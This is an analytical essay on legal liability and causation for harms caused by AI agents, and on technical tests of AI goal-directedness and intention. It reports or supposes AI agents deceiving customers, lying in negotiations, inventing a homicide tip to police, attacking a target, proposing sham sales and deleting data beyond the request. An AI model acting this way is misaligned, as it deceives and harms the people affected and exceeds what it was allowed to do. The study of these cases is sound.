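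Gervais and Nay propose a narrower role for criminal law, based on recklessness and endangerment. Prosecutors would focus on a person's decision to deploy a dangerous system, as they focused on how Rafaela Vasquez had watched the road. The guilty mind and the guilty act would then belong to the same person at the same time. However, an endangerment offence like the one in her case could not apply to an agent that misleads customers about their purchases, though it could apply to one that controls a vehicle or a hospital pump.

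Some offences punish companies for failing to prevent a crime. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK has been criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. But the offence requires a person to commit the fraud, and an AI agent is not a person. Parliament could extend the offence to cover conduct by software that would be fraud if a human with the same information had done it. A court would still have to decide what kind of human to compare the software with, but the penalty would be a fine on a company that had failed to take precautions, which is easier to justify than imprisoning someone who knew nothing.

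The Law Commission does not assume every such gap needs filling. People already cause some harm for which nobody is criminally responsible, and it would ask whether a particular gap defeats the purpose of criminal liability. For the heaters, compensation and consumer protection rules may be enough. The case for a new offence is stronger where a company profits from thousands of small deceptions and no single customer loses enough to sue.

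President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the federal laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, along with other applicable criminal laws, against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, or who use it during such access to further another crime. This expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

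The order directs prosecutors to enforce existing statutes. It creates no offence and does not change the mental state that any offence requires, and an executive order could not remove the word "intentionally" from the hacking law. A user who sends an agent to steal data therefore becomes a higher priority for prosecutors. Read alone, the order's words might also seem to cover the researcher whose agent queried the state database, if someone later misused the data. But prosecutors would still have to prove the intent that each statute requires when a user asked only for statistics or heater sales.

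## When an agent's own choice interrupts causation

A customer who sues the heater shop for carelessness must prove that the carelessness caused his loss, but not that anyone meant to lie. Suppose he bought a heater because the AI agent told him it had passed a safety test. He left it on overnight, and it set fire to his sitting room. He would not have bought it without the agent's message, and the agent would not have sent that message without the shopkeeper's instruction. The shopkeeper could accept all this but argue that she asked only for sales, and that the agent's choice to invent the test was an intervening act, which broke the legal link between her conduct and the fire.

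### Kettles and free choices

If a man puts a kettle on the stove and the steam scalds a guest, the boiling does not interrupt causation, because it is how his act took effect. The legal scholar Glanville Williams used the example of a kettle in 1989 to explain why people are different. One person can urge another to do something, and make it much more likely, without causing it in the way that a stove makes water boil.

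The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) quotes this passage because the House of Lords had relied on it in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had handed a syringe of heroin to a man who injected himself and died. The Lords overturned his manslaughter conviction, holding that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it himself. Lord Bingham reasoned that criminal law generally assumes free will. He also quoted H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, which supplies the usual test. Under that test, a later act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if it is the "free, deliberate, and informed" act of someone who is not working with him.

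Lord Bingham listed exceptions for the young, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, deception and mistake. The exception for the young explains why the nurse's five-year-old son in *Michael* did not break the causal link between the mother and her baby's death. The exception for deception would also cover the man with the burnt sitting room, who chose to leave the heater on after a lie about its safety misled him.

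Even an informed adult's choice does not always break the chain of causation. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw sulphuric acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. He later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions broke the chain. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, and academic critics argue that its decision departed from *Kennedy*.

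*Kennedy* depends on treating a responsible adult as the author of what he does, not on how sophisticated his decision is. A small child, for example, can make a deliberate choice without breaking the chain of causation. An AI agent's choice can look like the kind of act Hart and Honoré had in mind, because the agent may have more information than its user, may write out several options before picking one, and can respond differently to the same instruction each time. Under *Kennedy*, that sophistication is not enough to break the chain.

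When a responsible adult's act breaks the chain of causation, that adult can usually be held responsible instead, but if an AI agent's choice broke it, there might be no one to hold responsible.

### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this problem in a legal statement on 7 July 2026. The statement covers English private law and harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, but they have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on the new statement.

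The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that in the January draft this meant technology whose outputs nobody had determined or programmed in advance. The Taskforce associated such technology with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. The trading program in *Quoine* would fall outside this definition because its programmer had chosen the fallback price.

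Because AI has no legal personality, it cannot be liable, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The final version adds that some duties remain with a person or organisation no matter who or what does the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which could be liable if a fault in another company's diagnostic tool harms a patient, even if the trust took every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Such a duty protects the patient almost as well as vicarious liability would. But only certain relationships create one, and a shop's relationship with its customers probably does not.

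On causation, the Taskforce distinguishes misuse by a third party from the AI's own autonomous acts. It compares misuse to a stabbing. A knife manufacturer knows that criminals may use its knives, but it is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer or deployer to be liable.

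A&O Shearman doubt the comparison between AI models and knives because misuse of a model could do far more damage. A knife manufacturer also loses control of a knife once it sells it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can often monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. The exception for misuse that someone could have prevented may therefore matter much more for AI than for knives.

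For autonomous acts, by contrast, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for the harm, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and adds that much would depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

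The two rules are hard to apply to a user who sets a vague goal and hopes the agent will cheat. The developer will probably not be liable if a court sees the user as a bad actor misusing the agent, but is highly likely to be liable if the court sees the cheating as the agent's autonomous act, even though the instruction and the harm are the same.

### Like a human decision, but no break

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes autonomous acts as "closer in substance to human decisions", but reports that the Taskforce treats them differently from a criminal's decision to use a knife. If the test were resemblance to a human decision, an agent's choice should break the chain of causation too.

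In its draft, the Taskforce had accepted that a system's learning of new behaviour could count as an intervening act, like a natural disaster so extreme that it eclipses the defendant's wrong. But it expected courts to be slow to reach that conclusion, because policy favours finding a person liable. In its February 2026 response, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that a model's outputs are neither natural events nor human acts, the two usual categories of intervening act. It warned that treating them as a new category would leave injured people with a "justice gap".

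This is a good reason to want someone to pay, but it does not explain why the developer or deployer counts as having caused the harm. The child in *Michael* suggests a better explanation: the law has long accepted that a choice can be real and still not break the chain of causation if no responsible person made it. On this view, an AI agent's act can resemble a human decision and still leave the chain intact.

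The answer may still vary between areas of law. Lord Bingham wrote in *Kennedy* that causation is "not a single, unvarying concept". A court could hold that an agent's choice did not break the chain of causation when an injured customer seeks compensation, yet hesitate to hold the same in a manslaughter trial, where the need to find someone who can pay is not a reason to convict.

Law firms also draw different conclusions from the statement about greater autonomy. Pinsent Masons report that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman report the Taskforce's concession that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable without developing the existing law. Both could be right, because greater autonomy makes it easier to foresee that something will go wrong but harder to foresee what it will be.

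Sometimes no single human contribution is a but-for cause. Suppose the developer, the sales platform and the shopkeeper each neglected a safeguard, and any two of these failures were enough to let the lie through. Each could then correctly say that the fire would have happened even without their own failure. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English law sometimes deals with this by asking whether a defendant's breach "materially contributed to the damage". The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not take this approach to AI.

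### How to describe what the agent did

The exception for unforeseeable acts depends on how broadly the "kind" of act is described. Hardly anyone could have foreseen an agent "telling this customer that this heater passed a safety test", but everyone could have foreseen it "doing something harmful", so a defendant will want the narrow description and a claimant the wide one.

The Taskforce's definition of AI rules out the narrowest descriptions of an agent's acts. If unpredictable outputs are part of what makes something AI, the exception would cover nearly every autonomous act under those descriptions. Courts would still have a wide range of more general descriptions to choose from.

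*Field* shows how much can depend on this choice, although the issue there was whether a man's decision was informed, not whether it was foreseeable. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, persuaded him to change his will and secretly drugged him for months. In October 2015 Farquhar died after taking whisky and a prescribed sedative. Prosecutors said Field had given him the whisky, the sedative or both, or had smothered him, but there was no medical evidence of smothering. A jury convicted Field of murder.

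In 2021, the judges in Field's first appeal upheld his conviction. They described Farquhar as drinking strong whisky with someone he believed would look after him. In their view, Field's secret wish for Farquhar to die changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing, so Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed. They compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

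In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal described the same act as drinking whisky, which Farquhar knew he was doing and often did. The swimmer had relied on a promise, but nothing suggested that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to help him if he became ill. On this description his decision was informed, so under *Kennedy* the court had to overturn the conviction. Serious faults in the directions to the jury were another reason for overturning it. The judges ordered a retrial and gave prosecutors permission to ask the Supreme Court whether *Kennedy* needs reconsidering.

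The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police raises the same difficulty. Suppose detectives had acted on it and questioned an innocent man, who lost his job as a result. The act was probably unforeseeable if it is described as a model posing as a murder witness, but much easier to foresee if it is described as a model submitting invented material through a real website's form. The task required the model to invent example tasks and perform them on real webpages.

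One way to choose between such descriptions is to ask which acts the same precaution would prevent. Blocking all form submissions would have stopped the false tip, as well as a false insurance claim or job application. A careful tester therefore didn't need to predict which form the model would fill in, so it makes sense to treat all these acts as one kind. In the heater example, having a person check every safety claim would catch an invented test, certificate or recall. The precaution has to be reasonable, since never using AI agents would prevent every act by an agent.

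Reported incidents widen the range of acts that a developer or deployer ought to foresee. One example is the intrusion into Hugging Face, which Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses alongside the statement.

### How people assign causation

Hart and Honoré thought legal ideas of causation often rest on common sense. How ordinary people see an agent's choice therefore matters, particularly in the United States, where juries often decide whether a defendant caused the harm.

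*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with just under 700 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which someone or something hacked bank accounts and money was lost, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. Participants also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

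In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system decided to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causation rating of 80 and the user 42. They also thought the AI was more blameworthy and better able to foresee the loss. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In the third, the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking.

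| What happened in the story | Causation rating: person | Causation rating: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person ordered the AI to hack | 82 | 62 |
| Person asked for money, AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI ordered the person to hack | 56 (AI's order) / 84 (person's hacking) | see left |
| AI asked for money, person chose to hack | 93 | 27 |

In the fourth story, the person who carried out the AI's order scored 84 and the AI that gave it scored 56.

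When the user ordered the hacking, participants attributed it to her rather than to the AI, much as a court attributes a hammer blow to the person who swung the hammer. They saw the AI as the main cause when it chose the hacking itself. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference, although an agent that abandons its user's task for a project of its own is much further from being her instrument than one that chooses only how to do the task.

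These results do not show that the AI's discretion alone changed the ratings, because the user also went from ordering a crime to making an innocent request between the first two stories in the table. That could lower her rating whatever the AI did. Reversing the roles gives a more helpful comparison, in which an AI that hacked under orders was rated 62 and a person who did the same was rated 84. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

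The fourth experiment added a developer who had either discovered in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Participants also thought the developer was well able to foresee the loss. Carro and Lagnado point out that participants may have meant only that the developer could foresee attacks on banks in general, not this particular hack. Foresight of that general sort is close to the Taskforce's test, which concerns kinds of acts.

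In the last experiment, the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, her causation rating fell from 51 to 25, even though her conduct was the same. A defendant might therefore benefit just from describing an agent to a jury as several components.

Participants' judgements match the doctrine when a user orders the harmful act, but only partly when the agent chooses it. In the second case, they saw the AI as the main cause, whereas the Taskforce would still usually hold a developer or deployer liable, although nobody asked participants who should pay. They also rated each party on a separate scale, and their score of 51 for the user shows that they still considered her a cause. In the first experiment, they put the likelihood of the loss at 38 out of 100 without the user and 16 without the AI. On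 those averages, both would probably pass the but-for test in a civil case.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A jury that saw the AI as the main cause might otherwise be tempted to excuse the people behind it. The rule applies to civil defendants, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

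Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The shopkeeper could not escape liability by saying that the agent invented the safety test on its own, but she could still argue that the fire started in a faulty socket, that the platform should have checked the agent's messages, or that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected the agent to lie about safety.

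The last argument is close to the one the statute forbids. A sensible reading is that she may dispute whether anyone could have foreseen this kind of conduct, but may not rely on the fact that a machine chose it. Californian courts would then have the same difficulty as English courts in deciding how broadly to define that kind of conduct.

AB 316 creates no new claim. A customer who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant failed to take ordinary care, that the customer suffered harm, and that the failure caused the harm. Rerunning the agent with a safeguard in place might help prove causation.

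### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further, though its rules protect fewer victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. British law currently imposes this liability only for AI built into physical products.

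Suppose a family asks an AI agent to free up space on a computer, and the agent deletes their photographs and the only backup. The family must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the Directive covers, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer cannot treat the agent's decision as an intervening act by somebody else, because the decision is part of how the product behaves. Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

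The deletion alone does not prove a defect, since the family asked for space and may have approved it. But the Directive makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If the family prove a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

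Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. The company that lost sales because of an agent's invented complaints could not claim, nor could a customer whose only loss was paying too much for a heater. The customer whose sitting room burned could sue the heater's manufacturer, but a claim against the agent's developer would be harder because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. The developer would argue that the false safety claim was only information, and the customer would have to show that the defect lay in the software that produced it.

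An agent released in November 2026, before that date, remains under the old directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if a later update substantially modifies the agent, under the recitals the modified version counts as newly placed on the market.

What people could have known still matters, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence.

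## Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

A court can find a product defective without deciding whether it pursued a goal. But a court that followed Gervais and Nay would ask whether the heater shop's AI agent invented the safety test to make sales or got a fact wrong. A single false message fits both explanations, so the court would need a standard for deciding when software acts for a purpose.

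Computer scientists have proposed several tests, none of which depends on whether the software is conscious. Some draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

### Changing what an action leads to

A stone that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it is not there to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the stone would do nothing differently. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would change its price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

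*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, in the computer science sense, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently.

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooling unit. The thermostat still switches the unit on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. A trading program with the fixed rule "sell when the price falls by 5%" also fails, because it keeps selling even if the exchange introduces a fee that makes every such sale lose money. A planning program that estimates the profit from each possible trade before choosing one will stop making those sales, provided it has information about the fee. All three may have worked well before the change, so their earlier records would not distinguish them.

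Kenton and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and give the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left.

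A further experiment can distinguish a system's ends from its means. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse should adapt by setting off away from the cheese. But if the experimenters also hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, it no longer has any reason to respond to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Researchers could test the heater agent similarly, using simulated customers whose purchases did not depend on safety claims. If the agent then stopped inventing safety tests, that would be good evidence that it had lied in order to make sales.

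The result depends on what counts as part of the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently for a cooling unit, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. A program that has finished learning by trial and error usually fails on its own but passes together with its training. The Singapore courts reasoned similarly in *Quoine*. B2C2's program would have kept its fallback price of ten bitcoin whatever the consequences, but Boonen had already changed the figure twice for reasons of his own, so the judges examined his reasons.

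That approach works less well for the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high. Their training responds to profit, so the training and the program together pass the test. But the owner who started the training may never have thought about punishing a rival's price cuts, so including the training can reveal a purpose that no person had.

An AI agent built on a language model can pass the test without being retrained. The model's internal settings normally stay the same while it works, but the agent can receive a message about a new fee and change its plan within the same task.

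Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer also depends on what the experimenters record. If they record sales but not profit, sales will look like the final goal even if the system pursues them only for profit.

Another weakness matters more for the instrument rule. When Kenton and colleagues tried their method on a game in which a human and a robot share a goal, it wrongly attributed both players' decisions to a single agent. The same could happen with a user and an AI agent that served her perfectly. The method might then show that the goal was pursued, but not which of the two made a particular decision.

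### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

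A goal alone does not predict how competently a system will pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider a range of predictions, one for every level of success the system could achieve. Each prediction is as random as it can be while still reaching that level, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then use whichever prediction fits the actual behaviour best. For one choice among n options, the score is:

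score = average of [log₂ p(option chosen) − log₂ (1/n)]

Here p is the probability of the system's chosen option under the best-fitting prediction, and 1/n is its probability under random choice. The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision.

Suppose a purchasing agent chooses among four towel suppliers every morning. One is the cheapest that day, and the other three charge the same higher price. The agent picks the cheapest on 90% of mornings. The best prediction based on the goal of a low price assigns a probability of 0.9 to the cheapest supplier and 0.033 to each of the others. Under random choice, each supplier has a probability of 0.25. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033/0.25), or about 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits. An agent that always chose the cheapest supplier would score 2 bits, and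 one that chose at random would score 0.

A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, but it can score highly for consistently working against a goal. If one supplier were clearly the most expensive, an agent that picked it every morning would score 2 bits for the goal of low prices, because that pattern is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

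They tested the score on a small simulated grid, where a program tries to reach a corner while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made more of the program's moves random, the score fell towards zero. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the program still played as well as possible. More ways of moving led to the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence of pursuing it. Likewise, if almost every visitor to a shop buys a heater, an agent's heater sales there are little evidence that it is pursuing sales.

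When an agent takes orders, the goal it is measured against has to include the order. Suppose half of a company's users ask for the cheaper of two couriers and half ask for the faster, more expensive one, and the agent always complies. It scores 0 on the goal of low cost, because it picks each courier half the time, but the full 1 bit on the goal of doing what the user asked. The second score roughly measures how reliably the agent works as its users' instrument.

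A high score does not show that the observer has found the right goal. If the cheapest towel supplier is always also the nearest, the goal of a short delivery route predicts the agent's choices as well as the goal of a low price. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to return to the method of changing the world and watching for a response, for instance by making a distant supplier the cheapest. An observer also cannot reliably use the score to tell an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a final outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the final one.

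The choice of what to measure can also make the score meaningless. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. But if the observer overlooks the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

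Computing the score requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, so a log of what the agent did is not enough. This is manageable on a grid of 40 squares but much harder for an agent that negotiates with strangers online.

### Between the lowest and highest chance

Courts usually ask about a particular harm rather than a system's general goals. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, develops a measure for this purpose called the intention quotient. It locates the system's actual behaviour between the behaviour that would make the outcome least likely and the behaviour that would make it most likely:

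intention quotient = (P_actual − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the outcome is that a hesitant customer comes to believe a false claim about a heater's safety. Some customers misread the product page, so this would happen 10% of the time even if the agent were as careful as possible. If the agent did everything it could to mislead customers, it would happen 80% of the time. It actually happens 75% of the time. The quotient is (0.75 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 0.93.

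The thesis calls the denominator "agency", meaning how much the outcome depends on the system's choices. Here it is 0.70. If the lowest and highest chances were 0.74 and 0.76, the quotient would be 0.5, but it would be almost useless as evidence because the system's choices would hardly affect the outcome.

Cano Córdoba applies the measure to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian near a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. Cano Córdoba draws no conclusion unless the agency is at least 0.5. Above that threshold, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the original scene the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, so the collision alone was not enough to judge intention.

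The program then varied how slippery the road was, how readily the pedestrian stepped out and whether the truck was there. It averaged the results, giving more weight to scenes in which the driver had more influence. A driver designed to hit the pedestrian when it got the chance ended with a quotient of 0.86, and a cautious driver ended with 0.14. A third driver, which ignored the pedestrian's position, was still between the two thresholds after 100 scenes, at 0.53.

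These results match the way the drivers were built, which is encouraging, though the thesis accepts that proper validation would involve comparing the scores with people's judgements. The thesis also suggests that an intermediate quotient can indicate recklessness or negligence, but this fits the legal categories only loosely. A driver who sees a pedestrian and doesn't care may behave exactly like one who never notices her, but after *R v G* only the first is reckless in English criminal law.

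The measure leaves out beliefs. In one of the thesis's examples, a car's camera misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80. The car speeds up where it should slow down, so it gets a high quotient for speeding even though it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users this is equivalent to deliberate speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road and hold the manufacturer to account, but not to find that anyone meant to break the law.

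The result also depends on which alternatives the agent is compared with. The thesis's simulation excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, because comparing a driver with a car that hardly moves would be unfair. A similar choice could decide the heater case. If the comparison included only agents that press every customer to buy, the lowest chance of a false belief might be 0.70 rather than 0.10. The quotient would then fall from 0.93 to 0.5, and the agency from 0.70 to 0.10, even though the agent behaved the same way.

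The thesis proposes setting the thresholds according to the standard of proof, with stricter ones for criminal cases. But a quotient of 0.93 measures how close the agent came to the most misleading behaviour available, not a 93% probability that it intended to mislead the customer. A court would still have to decide why the agent behaved that way.

### Separating a means from a side effect

One possible explanation is that the harm was only a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man named Bob who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob gains nothing from the car's destruction, but his intention quotient for it would be 1 because he has made it as likely as he could.

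The definition that Ward and colleagues use to separate the two refines an earlier one from Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner. The basic idea is to imagine that the outcome will happen anyway. If some other action would then be at least as good for the person or system, the outcome was part of the reason for the original action. In symbols, someone who chose action a intended outcome O if, for some alternative action b:

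U(a) ≤ U(b, with O fixed as a would have made it)

U is the expected value of the results to the agent making the choice. If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn the garage if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. A woman may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, but would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together satisfy the inequality. That set contains all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive.

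Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a second-hand van as cheaply as possible. The agent tells the seller, falsely, that it has a lower offer elsewhere, and the seller takes $1,000 off the price. Because he now has less money, he cancels a holiday. Suppose also that lying carries a small risk of losing the deal, which reduces its expected value by $50. The agent's options are then worth:

| Situation | Agent lies | Agent bids honestly |
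|---|---|---|
| As things are | $950 | $0 |
| Seller believes in a rival offer either way | $950 | $1,000 |
| Seller cancels his holiday either way | $950 | $0 |

If the seller already believed in a rival offer, bidding honestly would be better than lying, so the agent intended to create the false belief. Cancelling the holiday does not change the comparison, so it was a side effect.

This matches what lawyers call direct intent. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent, which a jury may find under *R v Woollin* when a defendant knew a side effect was virtually certain. Someone who blows up an airliner to claim insurance on the plane may not want the passengers to die, and would do the same if it were empty. Their deaths are a side effect under Ward and colleagues' definition, but an English jury could still find that the bomber intended them. To apply *Woollin* to software,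 a court would also need to know how likely the system had predicted the side effect to be.

The definition handles means and ends well in simple cases, but its results depend on how the analyst describes them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. Under the definition, the person who diverts the trolley intends it to hit the man, but she intends his death only if the analyst treats the collision and the death as one event.

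The same problem arises in the van example, where the buyer's saving of $1,000 is also the seller's loss. The loss counts as intended if the analyst records the two as one fact, and as a side effect if the analyst records them separately. A court should not let a finding about fraud depend on how the analyst records them.

Whether a result counts as intended also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. For the agent buying the van, the natural alternative is an honest bid, but a defendant might prefer a comparison with some other dishonest tactic.

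Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the 2018 definition. They imagine a video service whose software chooses programmes to maximise viewing time. Some viewers fall asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result by the software's measure. Under the 2018 definition, the software intends them to watch in their sleep. Under the newer one it does not, because those viewers would have kept the app running whatever it chose. This makes the newer definition better suited to law, since a defendant should not count as intending a lucky result just because she would have welcomed it.

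### Trying the tests on software

The van example assumed that we know how much the agent values each result. Nobody can simply look this up in a language model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which the researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour.

They apply this to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the far right, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another version, trained with coins in many places, would have looked much the same in the original game, but it stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it.

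Ward and colleagues then instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but not when the user mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another result shows that the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped helping once he said he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence guaranteed the outcome but also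 changed how GPT-4 assessed the request.

This problem affects most tests that change a prompt. Telling the van-buying agent that the seller already believes in a rival offer might also make honesty more prominent in the text. If the agent then stopped lying, a researcher could not be sure which change was responsible. It would help to repeat the test in many different wordings and to add irrelevant facts of similar length for comparison.

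Some experiments on 2026 models have a similar design, though the researchers were not calculating any of these scores. When Anthropic edited a transcript so that the target looked more clearly real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it, which suggests that the conduct did not depend entirely on treating the target as simulated. The result does not show what goal the attack served, because the edit left the exercise itself in place.

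The sham coffee sales in *CoffeeBench* would suit the behavioural test better. Researchers could tell both roasters that they had already met their revenue targets. If GPT-6 Astra then stopped proposing sham sales, that would be good evidence that the sales had been a means of meeting the targets. If it kept proposing them, the researchers would need another explanation.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader assessment, the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would give a system from 0 to 4 points for each of five features:

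- purpose, meaning that it works towards a stable objective;
- foresight, meaning that it anticipates consequences;
- volition, meaning that it starts actions without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, meaning that it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, meaning that its steps and explanations fit together.

The average places a system at one of five levels, from 0 (below 1) to 4 (at least 3.6). Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision might average 3.0 and so reach level 3. They would then require a lawyer to approve important clauses and limit the changes the system could make alone. The 3.0 average is hypothetical, and they describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation.

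The proposal's main attraction is that it treats these features as design choices. A developer can reduce an agent's temporal commitment by limiting its memory, or its volition by making it ask before starting a new subtask. A regulator could use the levels to decide which systems need closer supervision.

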